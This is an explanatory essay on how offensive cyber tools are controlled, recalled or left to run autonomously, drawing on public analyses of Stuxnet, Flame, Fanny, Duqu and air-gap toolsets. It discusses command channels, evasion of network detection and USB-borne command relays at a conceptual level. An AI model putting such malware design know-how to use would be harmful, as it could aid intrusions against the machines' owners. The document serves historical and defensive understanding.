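# Autonomy and remote control in offensive cyber tools

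## Command channels, kill switches and recall

Offensive cyber tools are programs that governments, criminals and others use to spy on, disrupt or damage someone else's computers. They differ widely in how much control their makers keep after release. Some need a person at a keyboard for every step, while others carry a complete plan and run it without outside contact. The difference shows most clearly when something goes wrong, such as when a tool spreads to machines that nobody meant to hit. Whether anybody can then stop it depends on choices its makers made months or years before. People who build AI agents (language models connected to tools, which plan and carry out a series of actions towards a goal) now face many of the same choices.

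An *implant* is malware (malicious software) that sits on a target computer and carries out its maker's orders or a built-in plan. Its *payload* is the part that does the intended harm, not the parts that spread or hide the implant. The *operator* is the person or organisation that launches the tool and wants to direct it. A *command channel* (often called "command and control", or C2) is any link the operator uses to send orders to an implant or receive reports from it. A *worm* is malware that copies itself from machine to machine without a person's help.

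### How an implant communicates

The implant usually opens the connection, because firewalls, which filter traffic at the edge of a network, tend to block incoming connections and allow ordinary outgoing web traffic. In a typical exchange, the implant looks up a domain name, connects to the server behind it, downloads any waiting orders, carries them out and sends back the results. It then stops communicating until the next exchange. A *callback* is a connection that the implant opens to an outside address to fetch orders, report or check a condition. In *Command & Control*, a University of Birmingham review of the techniques, Gardiner, Cova and Nagaraja (2014) call setting up a command channel an essential step of current attacks.

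The operator's end of a command channel consists of fairly ordinary internet services. *A Primer on the Proliferation of Offensive Cyber Capabilities* (DeSombre, Campobasso and colleagues, 2021) lists hosting, domain registration, private network services and server software among the components. Much of this comes from companies, which can withdraw it.

In 2009, a committee of the US National Research Council published a study of American cyberattack policy. Its technical chapter, *Technical and Operational Considerations in Cyberattack and Cyberexploitation*, gives a detailed public account of the wider range of arrangements. The mechanisms it describes are real, but the committee had no specific information on actual US capabilities and treated its American examples as hypothetical.

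At one end of the range, a human operator controls the tool live, typing commands, watching what happens and adjusting. The committee thought a narrowly targeted attack might well need this, because intelligence about the target is usually incomplete and the first attempts often fail.

With periodic callbacks, the operator leaves orders on a server and the implant collects them on its own schedule, so an order to stop reaches each machine only when that machine next calls. The National Academies describe a version used in criminal botnets, large collections of hijacked computers under one controller. Each computer tries several control servers in turn. If none answers, it generates a series of random-looking domain names and tries those. The controller knows the formula, so it can register one of the names just before the computers try it and regain control of them.

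With one-way orders, the operator can send commands but gets no reply. For example, an implant might inspect all the data arriving at a computer and do nothing until a particular pattern appears. Orders can also arrive long before they take effect. The Leaves worm of 2001 synchronised the clocks of infected machines so that they could act together later, which separated the command traffic from the attack that would set off alarms. To cancel such an attack, the operator would have had to reach every infected machine before the scheduled time.

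Some implants have no command link at all and act on a date or on something they find around them. Gardiner and colleagues report malware that runs only if certain files exist on the machine, or only under a particular username. Such conditions can make a tool's harm quite selective, but its maker cannot revise them afterwards. The National Academies say a "use and forget" weapon cannot be recalled once launched.

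### What the link gives and what it costs

An operator with a working channel can choose which machines to attack, when, and by what means. The implant can also report what kind of computer it has landed on and whether an attack worked. As long as the link is up, the operator can replace the implant's software entirely. The National Academies note that the program which arrives first is sometimes only a scanner and an update mechanism. In those cases, the operator sends the real payload after learning what the machine is.

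The remaining benefit is the ability to stop the tool, which the committee includes in command along with what to do and when to do it. *Recall* means stopping a tool after release, on every machine where it runs, before it does more than its operator wants. This is demanding because the operator needs a route to every copy, including those a worm has made on machines the operator does not know about, and the order has to arrive in time.

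Remote control also has four drawbacks. The first is detection, which often leads to the others. A program that calls home at regular intervals leaves a regular pattern in the network's records. Gardiner and colleagues advise defenders to check traffic against lists of known malicious domains and addresses, and to learn what their own network normally looks like so that they can spot periodic callbacks even from new malware. Encryption hides the commands, but defenders can still see the connection. Attackers respond by making their traffic look ordinary. According to *Technical Aspects of Cyber Kill Chain* (2016), they moved their commands onto the same protocols that ordinary applications use, which makes malicious traffic indistinguishable from the rest. That seems too strong, because the timing or destination of a callback can reveal it even when it looks exactly like a web request.

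The second drawback of a command channel is that it leaves a trail to the operators, and its structure may help investigators tie an attack to particular people. Operators add relays to lengthen the trail, but these do not remove it.

An operator can also lose control of implants when someone else seizes the command channel. If every implant calls one server, taking over that server cuts the operator off from all of them. *Technical Aspects of Cyber Kill Chain* gives this weakness as a reason why malware authors turned to peer-to-peer designs, in which infected machines pass orders among themselves. If the implants call a domain name, defenders can take over the name and point it at a *sinkhole*, a server of their own that receives the malware's callbacks. The sinkhole shows defenders which machines are infected, and may also let them control the implants if those implants accept commands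 from any server that answers.

A *signed command* carries cryptographic proof of who sent it, so an implant can reject orders from anyone else. The operator signs each command with a secret key, and the implant carries a matching public key that can check signatures but not create them. Defenders who seize the server or take the implant apart can cut the operator off, but they still cannot issue orders.

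Finally, a command link is useless where the target has no connection. An *air gap* is the absence of any network connection between a protected system and outside networks. Many systems thought to be air-gapped turn out to have connections. The National Academies mention forgotten dial-up modems, machines that go online briefly to collect updates, and utilities that join their control systems to the office network because managers want live data. In January 2003 the Slammer worm travelled from a corporate network through a remote computer into one utility's control centre and brought down a critical network there. Where the air gap is real, the operator must build the plan into the tool before sending it in, as Stuxnet's makers did against an Iranian uranium enrichment plant.

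### Stopping is not undoing

Stopping an offensive program ends some of its effects but not others. A website swamped with bogus requests in a denial-of-service attack recovers as soon as the requests stop. A damaged operating system may take only minutes to repair if its owner kept backups. But attackers usually target a computer to affect what it controls, and the National Academies judge that these indirect effects are generally not reversible. In Aurora, a test staged by researchers at the Idaho National Laboratory, a cyberattack changed a generator's operating cycle until the machine destroyed itself, damage that a later stop order could not have undone.

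A command to an implant also cannot undo some effects on information. It cannot retrieve files the implant has already sent out. And an organisation that finds one database deliberately corrupted may have to doubt all its others, whether or not anyone tampered with them.

Stopping a tool is most useful while it is still spreading or waiting to act, which is also when the operator may know least about where all the copies are.

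### Who can stop it, and what happens in silence

Most of what matters about a given tool is who can send a stop command that it will execute and what it does when it receives no signal.

A *kill switch* is a condition or signal that makes a program stop, whether or not anyone designed it for that purpose. Someone other than the operator may be able to trigger it, as was the case with WannaCry, the ransomware worm of 2017. A kill switch is not the same as recall, since it may work on only some machines, or only before the payload has run.

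The second question concerns *behaviour on lost contact*. A program that loses contact with its operator can continue, stop, or take some more harmful action. The last option requires a *dead man's switch*, a mechanism that triggers an action when an expected signal or connection disappears. The program cannot easily determine why contact was lost. Defenders may have cut the channel, the operator may have been arrested, or somebody may have unplugged a router. In an example from the National Academies, a submarine's office network might connect to the internet in port and lose the connection at sea. An implant on that network that shut itself down after a week without contact would stop working during the first long voyage.

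Every answer has a price, and the operator pays some of it whichever way the design goes.

| Design choice | What the operator gains | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can send the stop | A stop is possible even if the operator has vanished | Defenders can end the attack |
| Only the operator can send it, by signed command | Outsiders cannot halt or hijack the tool | If the operator loses the key or the channel, nobody can send a stop |
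| Nobody can send it | There is no command to forge | A mistake runs to its end |
| On silence, continue | Cutting the link does not save the target | The operator loses recall at the same moment |
| On silence, stop | Stray copies shut themselves down | Defenders win by blocking the link |
| On silence, do something worse | Defenders hesitate to cut the link | An ordinary network fault can set off harm nobody ordered |

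Some combinations of these choices work badly. A worm that accepts only signed commands and keeps running when it receives none makes sense for the operator until the operator loses the command channel. After that, no one can order it to stop, and people have to clean or disconnect the infected machines. A tool that stops when it loses contact avoids this problem, but it has to contact its operator regularly to keep running, and each contact gives defenders another chance to notice it.

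### The weapon that cannot report

*The Damoclean sword of offensive cyber*, a 2019 journal article, compares a cyber weapon that a state has planted in an adversary's systems for use in a future crisis to a sleeper agent. The article points out that the weapon cannot report its status without risking detection, so the state cannot be sure that it still works until the time comes to trigger it.

An implant's owner may not know whether it still works, because the target system changes constantly. An administrator can close an unused access point with a few keystrokes, and a new scan can find and delete a malicious program within minutes. The National Academies stress that the attacker may get no notice of these changes. Some implants can report back, however, and the same committee describes ones that send status reports disguised as web traffic or name lookups. An owner can gain some assurance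 by accepting some risk of discovery, but cannot have complete assurance without risk. On a closely watched network, the owner may have to choose between nearly complete assurance and nearly complete secrecy.

Nuclear planners have faced a related problem for decades. Nuclear weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it and never launch otherwise, but these two requirements are in tension. According to an article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, the political scientist Peter Feaver named this the "always/never" dilemma.

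In *A cyber SIOP?* (2017), whose title refers to the American nuclear war plan, Austin Long compared nuclear and cyber command and concluded that both need communications that are reliable, secure and able to survive an attack, among other qualities, though cyber forces perhaps need these to a lesser degree. He reasoned that a command system need not outlast the forces it commands. The US Air Force then planned to station its cyber teams at five bases, which a handful of nuclear strikes could disable, whereas destroying its 450 missiles in hardened silos would take hundreds. When he wrote, authority to launch an offensive cyber operation rested with the President and the Secretary of Defense, as it did for nuclear weapons, and he saw pressure to give some of it to regional commanders.

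Long wrote mostly about the chain from political leaders to the people at the keyboards. He touched on the separate link from the keyboard to the implant when he observed that cutting the cables between Europe and the United States could leave American operators without access to some targets, even if orders still reached them. He also doubted that anyone could easily confirm the result of an attack. Pilots about to fly against an air defence system that looks intact would want more than an assurance that malware had disabled it, particularly as the defender might be faking the damage. He therefore suggested checking the result with a second, independent source of intelligence.

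The owner of a planted cyber weapon cannot be sure that it will always work when ordered, which is a more realistic goal for a nuclear missile. Technicians can inspect a missile in its owner's silo, but an implant sits on the opponent's computer, where the opponent can change or delete it and the owner can hardly check it without being detected. The owner can do more to ensure that the implant never acts without authorization, for instance by building it to do nothing without a fresh signed command. But a defender who blocks the command channel then disarms the implant, perhaps without knowing it was there.

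## Stuxnet: sabotage code for a plant with no outside connection

Stuxnet was a worm built to sabotage the gas centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. The antivirus company VirusBlokAda reported it in June 2010, a year after the earliest known copies of its main version. The security company Symantec then spent months analyzing it, and its researchers Nicolas Falliere, Liam O Murchu and Eric Chien published an updated dossier in February 2011. Stuxnet could carry out its sabotage without outside orders. It also contacted servers from which its operators could send it new code, a feature that popular accounts tend to leave out.

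### Why the plan had to travel with the worm

A frequency converter drive sets the speed of a centrifuge's motor, and a small industrial computer called a programmable logic controller controls the drives. Engineers write the controller's program on an ordinary Windows computer, using Siemens software called Step 7, and load it through a cable. The controller can then run with the Windows computer unplugged.

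These Windows computers often have no connection to the internet or even to the plant's internal network. An operator with full control of the office network might therefore have been unable to send orders to the target computer. Symantec judged that this computer was unlikely to have outbound internet access, and found that Stuxnet itself contained every function needed for the sabotage.

Stuxnet's makers could not count on a live operator to make up for gaps in their intelligence, so they had to do most of their work in advance. In a reconstruction it labelled as speculation based on the worm's features, Symantec suggested that the attackers would first have needed the plant's design documents, because every controller has its own configuration. They would then have built a copy of the equipment to test their code on. Symantec thought the full cycle might have taken five to ten core developers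 six months.

In Symantec's account, the path from first infection to controller ran roughly as follows:

1. Someone brought the worm into an organisation, probably on a removable drive. It may have been an insider or a contractor, who may not have known about it. The operators could still choose where to do this.
2. On each new computer, the program checked the version of Windows, the security software and the date, and then either installed itself or quit.
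3. It copied itself across the local network, onto removable drives and into Step 7 project files, where engineers keep a controller's program. What it found within reach determined which computers it infected next.
4. On a computer with Step 7, it replaced the component that carries traffic to and from the controller. It then tested whether the controller ran the right equipment, and left other controllers alone.
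5. If the test succeeded, it wrote its own code into the controller. It used one of two nearly identical attack sequences, depending on which of two manufacturers had supplied more of the drives.
6. The code in the controller recorded the drives' speeds for about 13 days at the fastest, waited two more hours, sent the drives false commands and went back to recording. When one controller began its attack, the worm also triggered the others on the same connection.
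7. Meanwhile, the replaced component hid the new code from any engineer who inspected the controller's program.

After the first step, everything Stuxnet did followed rules its makers had written in advance. The rules also determined when it would start damaging the machines, based on a counter inside the controller.

Specialists who had the whole program still could not say exactly what it had done. Stuxnet contained a second attack, aimed at a larger model of Siemens controller, and Symantec believed this attack was disabled or unfinished. Langner (2011), an industrial security specialist, found deliberate disabling implausible, partly because in his laboratory tests the worm searched controllers for data connected with that attack. But he wrote that nobody knew whether the second attack had run at Natanz, and that it was equally uncertain whether the objects that cameras had recorded leaving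 the plant were broken centrifuges.

### What the callback servers could order

After installing itself, the worm tested for an internet connection by contacting one of two legitimate websites. If the test succeeded, it sent a web request to one of two servers, in Malaysia and Denmark, whose domain names suggested football sites. The request included the computer's name, network addresses and Windows version, and whether Siemens control software was present. The operators could therefore follow part of the worm's progress remotely and see when it reached a computer with that software.

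The server could reply with a program for the worm to run, and one byte of the reply determined whether it ran inside the process that had made the call or in a separate one. Symantec describes no order to begin an attack, pause one or choose a different target, but the operators could have written almost any order into a program and sent that. Symantec noted that they could have used the channel to install other tools or a new version of Stuxnet, though it had not detected them sending anything. They could also have given the worm new server addresses, but Symantec had found no copy with changed addresses.

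Stuxnet contained a routine for uninstalling itself. A program sent from the operators' servers could presumably have called that routine or replaced the worm with a version that did nothing. The operators therefore seem to have had the parts of a recall mechanism, at least for computers that could reach the servers.

If the Windows computer next to the controller had no outside connection, the servers could not get an order to it in time to change an attack, or receive a report that one was under way. The worm could operate without either. According to the security company Antiy's *Follow-up Analysis Report on the Stuxnet Worm*, when the connection failed, Stuxnet carried on from its local files.

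### How updates crossed a closed network

Infected computers on the same local network also updated one another. They compared their versions of Stuxnet, and any computer with an older version received the newer one and installed it. A new version on any one computer would eventually spread to all the other infected computers on that network, without any of them contacting a server.

Symantec's researchers gave two reasons for Stuxnet's peer-to-peer updates. The dossier suggests that they let computers without internet access receive updates through neighbouring computers that had it. In Dark Reading's *Stuxnet Updates Through P2P Communications* (2010), O Murchu said the makers added the mechanism as a precaution because they knew they might lose their servers. It serves both purposes, but only the first would have mattered from the day of release.

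The exchange generally worked only within a local network, so it could not replace the servers across the internet or reach computers with no network connection. Step 7 project files on removable drives could carry updates to those computers. When an engineer opened an infected project, the worm compared the version inside it with its own and ran the newer one. Later spying tools similarly used removable drives to carry commands.

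It is unclear whether Stuxnet checked who had made an update. Symantec's descriptions of the server replies and the exchange between computers mention version numbers, a checksum and encryption, but no signature. None of the three would have kept out a forger. Anyone can give a program a higher version number, and the worm itself recalculated the checksum whenever its settings changed. The encryption key was the same fixed string in every copy, so anyone who took one apart could read it. Stuxnet's makers did sign some of its files with stolen certificates, but only so that Windows would trust them. Symantec does not say that there was no check on who made an update, however, and its descriptions may have left one out.

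Stuxnet did not check updates for a signature, so outsiders could have used its update system against it. An engineer at Natanz who understood how copies exchanged updates could have introduced a harmless "newer" version and let it replace the others. Whoever took over the domain names could have run any program on the computers that contacted them. Symantec describes using the worm's traffic only to count infected machines and help inform their owners.

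### The older version

Symantec later discovered an earlier form of the worm, which it called version 0.5. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, in *Stuxnet 0.5*, traced it to a public malware-scanning service, where someone had submitted a copy in November 2007. The worm's operators had registered its server domains in 2005. This version attacked valves instead of motors, closing them to disturb the flow of uranium gas through the centrifuges. It spread only through infected Step 7 project files, which people carried on removable drives or sent each other.

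Stuxnet 0.5 connected to four control servers, all disguised as the same advertising agency. According to McDonald and colleagues, its makers could not control it in detail, and it could only download new code and update itself. The researchers argue that a worm meant for isolated networks had less need for detailed commands. Copies of version 0.5 on neighbouring computers also exchanged updates, though by a different method from later versions.

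The later versions' servers also could do little except send code for the worm to run. The main difference between the generations was how they spread. The later ones used several weaknesses in Windows to move across networks by themselves, so the operators had many more copies to keep track of.

Version 0.5 stopped contacting its servers after 11 January 2009 but could go on spreading until 4 July, so for almost six months new copies could appear that would never contact them. During that time, copies could get a new version only from a neighbouring computer or an infected file. The makers compiled the first known copy of the next generation on 22 June 2009, twelve days before version 0.5 was due to stop spreading. That looks like a planned handover, although McDonald and colleagues do not claim one. The two generations exchanged updates by different methods, so a new copy had no obvious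 way to replace an old one over the network, and the makers apparently relied on the built-in end date to retire version 0.5.

The final date stopped the spread but did not remove the files. Symantec's announcement *Stuxnet 0.5* reports that, years later, the company's sensors were still finding a few dormant copies in project files around the world.

### Spread beyond the target

On 20 July 2010, Symantec began monitoring traffic to the later version's callback servers. By 29 September it had counted about 100,000 infected computers, connecting from more than 40,000 internet addresses in over 155 countries. About 60% of the computers were in Iran, which leaves roughly 40,000 elsewhere, including some in Indonesia, India and the United States.

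The true total was probably higher, because the count included only machines that could reach the servers. New infections in Iran also stopped appearing in the count on 22 August. Symantec thought this was most likely because Iran had blocked connections to the servers, not because the worm had stopped spreading there.

Each copy of the worm carried a record of the computers it had passed through. Symantec used the records in 3,280 samples to trace about 12,000 infections back to five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. The attackers had infected these organisations between June 2009 and May 2010. The records contained 1,800 different network domain names. Symantec attributed the worm's spread beyond the original five organisations to their work with partner organisations.

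In the best-known account of the escape, the worm got out from inside Natanz. Sanger (2012) reported in the New York Times article *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* that the United States was running a sabotage programme called Olympic Games against Iran's enrichment plants, and that an element of it got out in the summer of 2010 because of a programming error. He told WGBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012) that the worm had failed to detect that it had left the plant's environment, and so kept spreading on the internet.

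The two accounts are hard to reconcile. Symantec's records show the worm infecting outside organisations a year before the summer of 2010, and its ordinary ways of spreading seem enough to explain how it travelled between business partners. An error in a later version might have increased the spread. The version compiled in March 2010 accounted for 69% of the infections Symantec traced, but Symantec suggested other explanations, including a luckier starting point and an incomplete set of samples.

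### The question in the Situation Room

Within days of the escape, according to Sanger, President Obama met Vice President Biden and the CIA director, Leon Panetta, in the White House Situation Room. "Should we shut this thing down?" Obama asked. His advisers said it was unclear how much the Iranians knew about the code, and that it was still causing them trouble. He decided to continue. In WGBH's version, he also asked whether the code could damage computers outside the plant, and officials assured him it could not.

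This account comes from participants whom Sanger did not name. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Obama ordered Stuxnet cyberattack, reports say. Did it leave US vulnerable?*, administration officials separately confirmed its main points to the Washington Post. Their confirmation supports the general account more than the exact words spoken in the meeting, and both reports may have relied on the same small group of people.

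Sanger also reported that newer versions hit Natanz in the following weeks, and according to WGBH's account, one of them brought down 1,000 centrifuges. Independent analysis has not confirmed this sequence. The three later-generation variants in Symantec's analysis all date from before the worm's public discovery. But McDonald and colleagues write that other, unrecovered versions exist, so the missing evidence does not refute Sanger's sources.

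The president reportedly asked about ending the operation. The operators could have done that by sending out no more new versions, but the copies already released would have kept spreading until their expiry date in June 2012.

### Which copies a stop order could still reach

The operators had about a month to use their servers after VirusBlokAda publicly reported the worm on 17 June 2010. By about 20 July, someone had redirected both domain names, cutting the operators off from every machine that relied on those domains. Symantec's description of the mechanisms is enough to work out roughly which copies a stop order could have reached, assuming the operators had one ready.

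| Where the copy was | Before the servers were lost | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Computer with internet access | Yes, at its next callback | Only if a newer copy reached its local network |
| Computer on a closed network | Only through an infected neighbour with internet access, or a newer copy that someone carried in | Only if someone carried in a newer copy |
| Computer on no network | Only through a removable drive or project file | The same |
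| Code already inside a controller | Not directly | Not directly |

A controller keeps running its program after an engineer unplugs the Windows computer, so removing the worm from that computer would not have removed the malicious code from the controller. To do that, the worm's operators would have needed an updated copy of the worm on a computer that connected to the same controller again, and the copy would have had to restore the original program.

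For the first month, the operators could most easily have recalled the stray copies on internet-connected computers, which they had the least reason to want. Every machine in Symantec's count could reach the servers, so a stop order sent in June could probably have reached most of those already infected. None of the sources describes an attempt to send one. The operators may have considered it risky, since analysts were already watching the worm and would probably have noticed the order and studied it for clues to the sender.

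After the servers were gone, the operators may have found it easier to reach the copies inside Natanz than those that had spread elsewhere. If Sanger's sources are right that newer versions arrived at the plant that summer, the operators still had a way in and could have sent a stop order in a newer copy by the same route. They had no comparable route to thousands of unrelated networks abroad. By then, stopping the copies on those networks depended on antivirus companies, Microsoft and the owners of the infected machines. On 2 August, Microsoft fixed the first of the weaknesses that had still been unpatched when the worm was discovered.

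Stuxnet also had a small kill switch that worked without its operators. Before installing itself, it looked for a particular value in the Windows settings and quit if the value was present. Symantec thought the value might mark machines that the worm should not infect. After analysts published it, administrators could in principle have protected their own computers, but no others, by setting the value before the worm arrived.

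### Precise targeting as a substitute for recall

Steven Bellovin, Susan Landau and Herbert Lin argue in *Limiting the Undesired Impact of Cyber Weapons* that a cyber weapon need not be indiscriminate, even when it runs without an operator. They set two conditions. Its user must be able to direct it at chosen targets, and hitting them must do little significant harm to anything else. If a weapon meets both conditions, stray copies and the ability to recall them matter much less.

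To meet the first condition, the attacker needs detailed technical knowledge of the target, and the weapon must check that its surroundings match those details before it acts. Serial numbers would be ideal for this check, if the attacker knows them and the program can read them. Bellovin, Landau and Lin compare an autonomous cyber weapon to a smart bomb whose camera is used both to guide it and to check for children near the target.

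The second condition can fail even when the weapon finds the right machine, because other systems may depend on that machine. In one example, an attacker disables a foreign ministry's mail server without realising that the health ministry uses it too. Corrupted data can be worse than a lost connection, since other computers may be able to handle a failed connection but not recognise false information.

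Stuxnet is their main example of a weapon whose code had to determine when to act. They write that it caused destruction only at Natanz, although it was found in several countries. Its makers also had a self-interested reason to avoid damage elsewhere, which would have attracted investigators and exposed the operation. Even in Sanger's account, the error affected the rules for spreading, not the test that released the sabotage code. After containment failed, that test apparently kept tens of thousands of stray copies from damaging equipment without anyone having to send a stop order.

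That is good evidence that targeting can limit physical damage. It is less convincing as evidence that a weapon doesn't need a means of recall, because targeting restricts only the payload, in this case the centrifuge code. Whoever controlled the callback servers could still run other software on roughly 40,000 infected computers outside Iran. If the worm did not authenticate its updates, anyone who took over the servers' domain names could have done the same, whatever the original operators intended.

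The owners of those computers also had to find and remove the worm, and Symantec called the infections outside the target noticeable collateral damage. Bellovin, Landau and Lin judge Stuxnet more favourably, partly because they count only significant harm. In *A Peer Review of the Latest Bellovin Paper on Cyber Weapons*, Aitel (2016) objected that a draft of their article used "cyber weapon" for both spying and attack tools, which he thought caused problems throughout. Stuxnet combined the two functions in one program, and even infected computers nowhere near a centrifuge sent their names and network addresses to an outside server.

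Stuxnet was probably also an easy case for the second condition, because few outside systems would have depended on the centrifuges from one minute to the next. A similar attack on an electricity supplier could match its target perfectly and still cut power to a hospital. Few attackers could gather as much information about a target as Stuxnet's did, or afford to build a copy of it for testing.

Besides making Stuxnet check for its target, its makers limited how far it could spread from each removable drive, gave it an expiry date and kept a way to send new versions. Bellovin, Landau and Lin acknowledge this ability to update it, writing that the operators did not treat Stuxnet as "fire and forget". These measures and the target checks were partial substitutes for recall, and Stuxnet's record cannot show how well any one of them would have worked alone.

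Bellovin, Landau and Lin also worry that once someone recovers a weapon, others can copy its methods or take it apart and reuse the code. They mention Irongate, later malware for control systems that appears to borrow several of Stuxnet's techniques. A target check does not prevent reuse, because the next user can replace it with another. A recall in July 2010 would not have prevented it either, since antivirus companies already had copies.

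## Commands carried by USB stick: Flame, Fanny and later spying tools

Spying on an isolated computer is harder in one respect than sabotaging it, because the stolen documents must get back to the operator to be of any use. Sabotage malware can achieve its goal, such as breaking a centrifuge, without ever reporting back. The path that spies use to get documents out of a closed network can often carry orders in as well.

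In most known cases, commands cross the air gap on a removable drive, such as a USB stick, that somebody uses on both sides. An infected computer with internet access receives orders from the operator's server and copies them to a hidden part of the drive. When someone plugs the drive into an infected computer on the isolated side, the malware there reads the orders, carries them out and saves the results to the drive. The connected computer sends these results to the server when the drive is plugged back in. Orders and results are therefore delayed until someone carries the drive across.

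### Fanny and Flame

*Equation Group* (2015), a report by the Russian security company Kaspersky, describes an early system of this kind. The spying group it covers, which Kaspersky had traced back to at least 2001, created a worm called Fanny in 2008. The worm spread on USB sticks in the Middle East and Asia, and Kaspersky thought its main purpose was to map air-gapped networks.

According to Kaspersky's technical analysis *A Fanny Equation*, Fanny reserved a hidden area of about one megabyte on each USB stick. On a computer without internet access, it stored basic facts there, such as the computer's name, the Windows version and a list of running programs. The operators could also use the area to send new components, changed settings or an order to copy a particular file. Kaspersky called this an "extremely slow method of communication" and took it as a sign of professional spying, since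 ordinary criminals do not use the method.

Fanny's makers also limited its spread by putting a counter in each copy. The counter went down with every successful infection, and when it reached one, the worm cleaned the stick and stopped spreading. This capped the length of each chain of infections from computer to computer, but not the number of chains that could start.

Kaspersky suggested that Fanny's operators might have used it to map some of Stuxnet's future targets. Fanny exploited two Windows weaknesses before Stuxnet did, which is good evidence that the developers were linked but weaker evidence about Fanny's target. Kaspersky said it did not know the target. About 59% of the Fanny infections it later counted were in Pakistan.

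Flame, a much larger spying program that became public in 2012, put more on the stick. *FLAME* (Botezatu, 2012), an analysis for the security company Bitdefender, describes a hidden database that held stolen documents, a log and copies of nine of Flame's own modules. When a stick arrived at an infected computer, Flame compared the modules on the stick with those on the computer and kept the newer ones, much as copies of Stuxnet updated one another over a local network. Modules marked as deleted in the database were also deactivated on the computer. If the database filled up, Flame discarded less valuable files to make room. It ranked office documents above engineering drawings, and photographs last.

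Flame copied documents to a USB stick only if the log on it had an entry from a computer that had successfully contacted the operators' servers. According to Botezatu, this was because data on such a stick had the best chance of reaching the operators. The person carrying the stick did not have to know it was being used this way.

Soon after news of Flame broke, its operators sent a removal program to infected computers that contacted servers they still controlled, according to IT World Canada's report on Symantec's research. Flame already had an uninstall feature, and Symantec did not know why the operators wrote a new program instead. In the Los Angeles Times' *Attackers try to wipe Flame virus from infected computers* (2012), Vikram Thakur of Symantec remarked on the operators' willingness to connect to servers that others might be watching.

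The operators could send the removal order directly to connected computers, but somebody would have had to carry it to an isolated one. Neither news report mentions that happening. Based on Botezatu's description, the operators could at least have deactivated modules on an isolated computer by sending in a USB stick that marked them as deleted, but analysts might still have been able to find the files.

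### Duqu's relay through other computers

An operator can reach a computer that has no internet connection without using a USB stick if it shares a network with a computer that is connected. Chien, OMurchu and Falliere, in *W32.Duqu*, describe a spying program from 2011 that reached computers this way. They believed that its creators had written Stuxnet or had access to its source code, and that they wanted design documents for a future attack on industrial facilities.

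A computer infected with Duqu could send its messages to another infected computer, which passed them on to the operators' server. This also reduced the number of computers making suspicious outside connections. Because the messages did not have to wait for someone to carry a USB stick, the operators could have had a nearly live link as long as every computer in the chain stayed on.

Duqu removed itself after 30 days by default, unless its operators sent a component that extended its life. If defenders shut down the servers, the remaining infections would eventually disappear, and Chien and colleagues noted that this could keep those infections from being discovered. EquationDrug, another of the Equation Group's programs, had a countdown timer that Kaspersky presumed would make it self-destruct after several months without commands. Stopping on lost contact suits spying because an implant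 that cannot send anything back is no longer useful to its operators, but investigators can still learn from it.

### ESET's survey of 17 toolsets

ESET (2021), a Slovak security company, compared the 17 known toolsets for attacking air-gapped networks, four of which had come to light in the first half of 2020. It drew on published work by more than ten organisations and added some of its own analysis to clarify technical details. Researchers knew three of the toolsets only from leaked documents and had no samples to examine.

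Most of the toolsets, which ESET called "connected", worked through an infected computer with internet access, as Fanny did. The rarer "offline" toolsets used no such computer, and all the evidence suggested that in those cases an operator or collaborator on site prepared the drive, ran the malware and took the stolen files away.

ESET found that in about half of the toolsets, information could only travel out of the isolated network. The malware inside had a fixed list of tasks, usually reconnaissance and theft, and the attacker could not update it or send it commands. The attacker could therefore receive stolen files from such a tool for years without being able to stop it.

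The other toolsets had a two-way link, but most accepted only a few commands, such as stealing files that matched a pattern or running a program from the drive. Even these would probably be enough for a recall, because the program on the drive could remove the malware.

All 17 toolsets used USB drives to cross the air gap. Academic researchers have demonstrated many other methods, and ESET described Mordechai Guri's team at Ben-Gurion University as especially prolific. *SPECTER Attack Uses USB Power Signals to Leak Data From Air-Gapped PCs* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a recent demonstration that leaks data from an already compromised computer through changes in USB power, including the charging of a phone. ESET knew of alleged attacks that used covert physical signals, but of no public, peer-reviewed analysis of any of them.

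All 17 toolsets in the survey were for spying, and at least one also had sabotage functions. This result is partly due to the survey's definition, which included only toolsets with an offline channel that could carry data back to the attacker. That excludes a tool that enters on a drive, does its damage and reports nothing. The survey is therefore good evidence of how spies cross an air gap, but it provides little evidence of how common sabotage is.

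### GoldenJackal and Ruby Jumper

In 2024, ESET described two more toolsets, both from GoldenJackal, a group that spies on governments and diplomats. GoldenJackal used the older one against a South Asian embassy in Belarus in August 2019. That toolset's central program, which ESET named GoldenDealer, ran on both sides of the air gap.

When the drive first reached the isolated computer, a disguised program on it probably tricked the user into installing the malware. When the drive returned to an internet-connected computer, GoldenDealer sent a description of the isolated computer to the operators' server. The server sent back one or more programs, which GoldenDealer copied to the drive. They ran the next time someone plugged the drive into the isolated computer, this time without a click. The operators could choose which computers should run each program, and a given program ran only once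 on each.

GoldenDealer also checked that a drive had been plugged into both an isolated and a connected computer before using it to exchange files, a precaution similar to Flame's. ESET never recovered the program that first infected the drives, or the one that must have copied stolen files onto them, so it partly inferred those steps from GoldenJackal's other tools.

GoldenJackal used the second toolset against a government organisation in the European Union between May 2022 and March 2024. This toolset divided the work among many small programs. Some collected files, some passed files and settings around the local network, and others sent the results out. One program spread malware and retrieved files by USB drive, though ESET did not think it was designed specifically for air-gapped systems.

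North Korean spies have since used the same method. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes a campaign called Ruby Jumper, which the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025. According to The Hacker News' *ScarCruft Uses Zoho WorkDrive and USB Malware to Breach Air-Gapped Networks* (2026), one of the campaign's tools created a hidden folder on any removable drive it detected and stored the operators' commands or the results there. Over the internet, the operators sent further malware through an ordinary cloud storage service.

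### How long a stop order takes

In a hypothetical example, an engineer takes a USB drive from an infected office computer to an infected isolated one every Monday and brings it back the same day. The implant on the isolated computer writes its report to the drive as soon as it is plugged in, before carrying out any new orders.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The operator issues a stop order just after the drive has made its Monday trip |
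| 7 | The drive carries the order in and the implant stops, but the report that comes back was written before it did |
| 14 | The drive picks up the confirmation and brings it back |

If the drive makes a trip every *T* days, an order issued at a random moment waits up to *T* days, or *T*/2 on average. The confirmation takes another *T* days. With a weekly trip, the whole exchange takes 7 to 14 days, or 10.5 on average. The internet part adds little delay. GoldenDealer, for example, checked for a connection every 30 minutes and requested new programs from its server whenever it had one.

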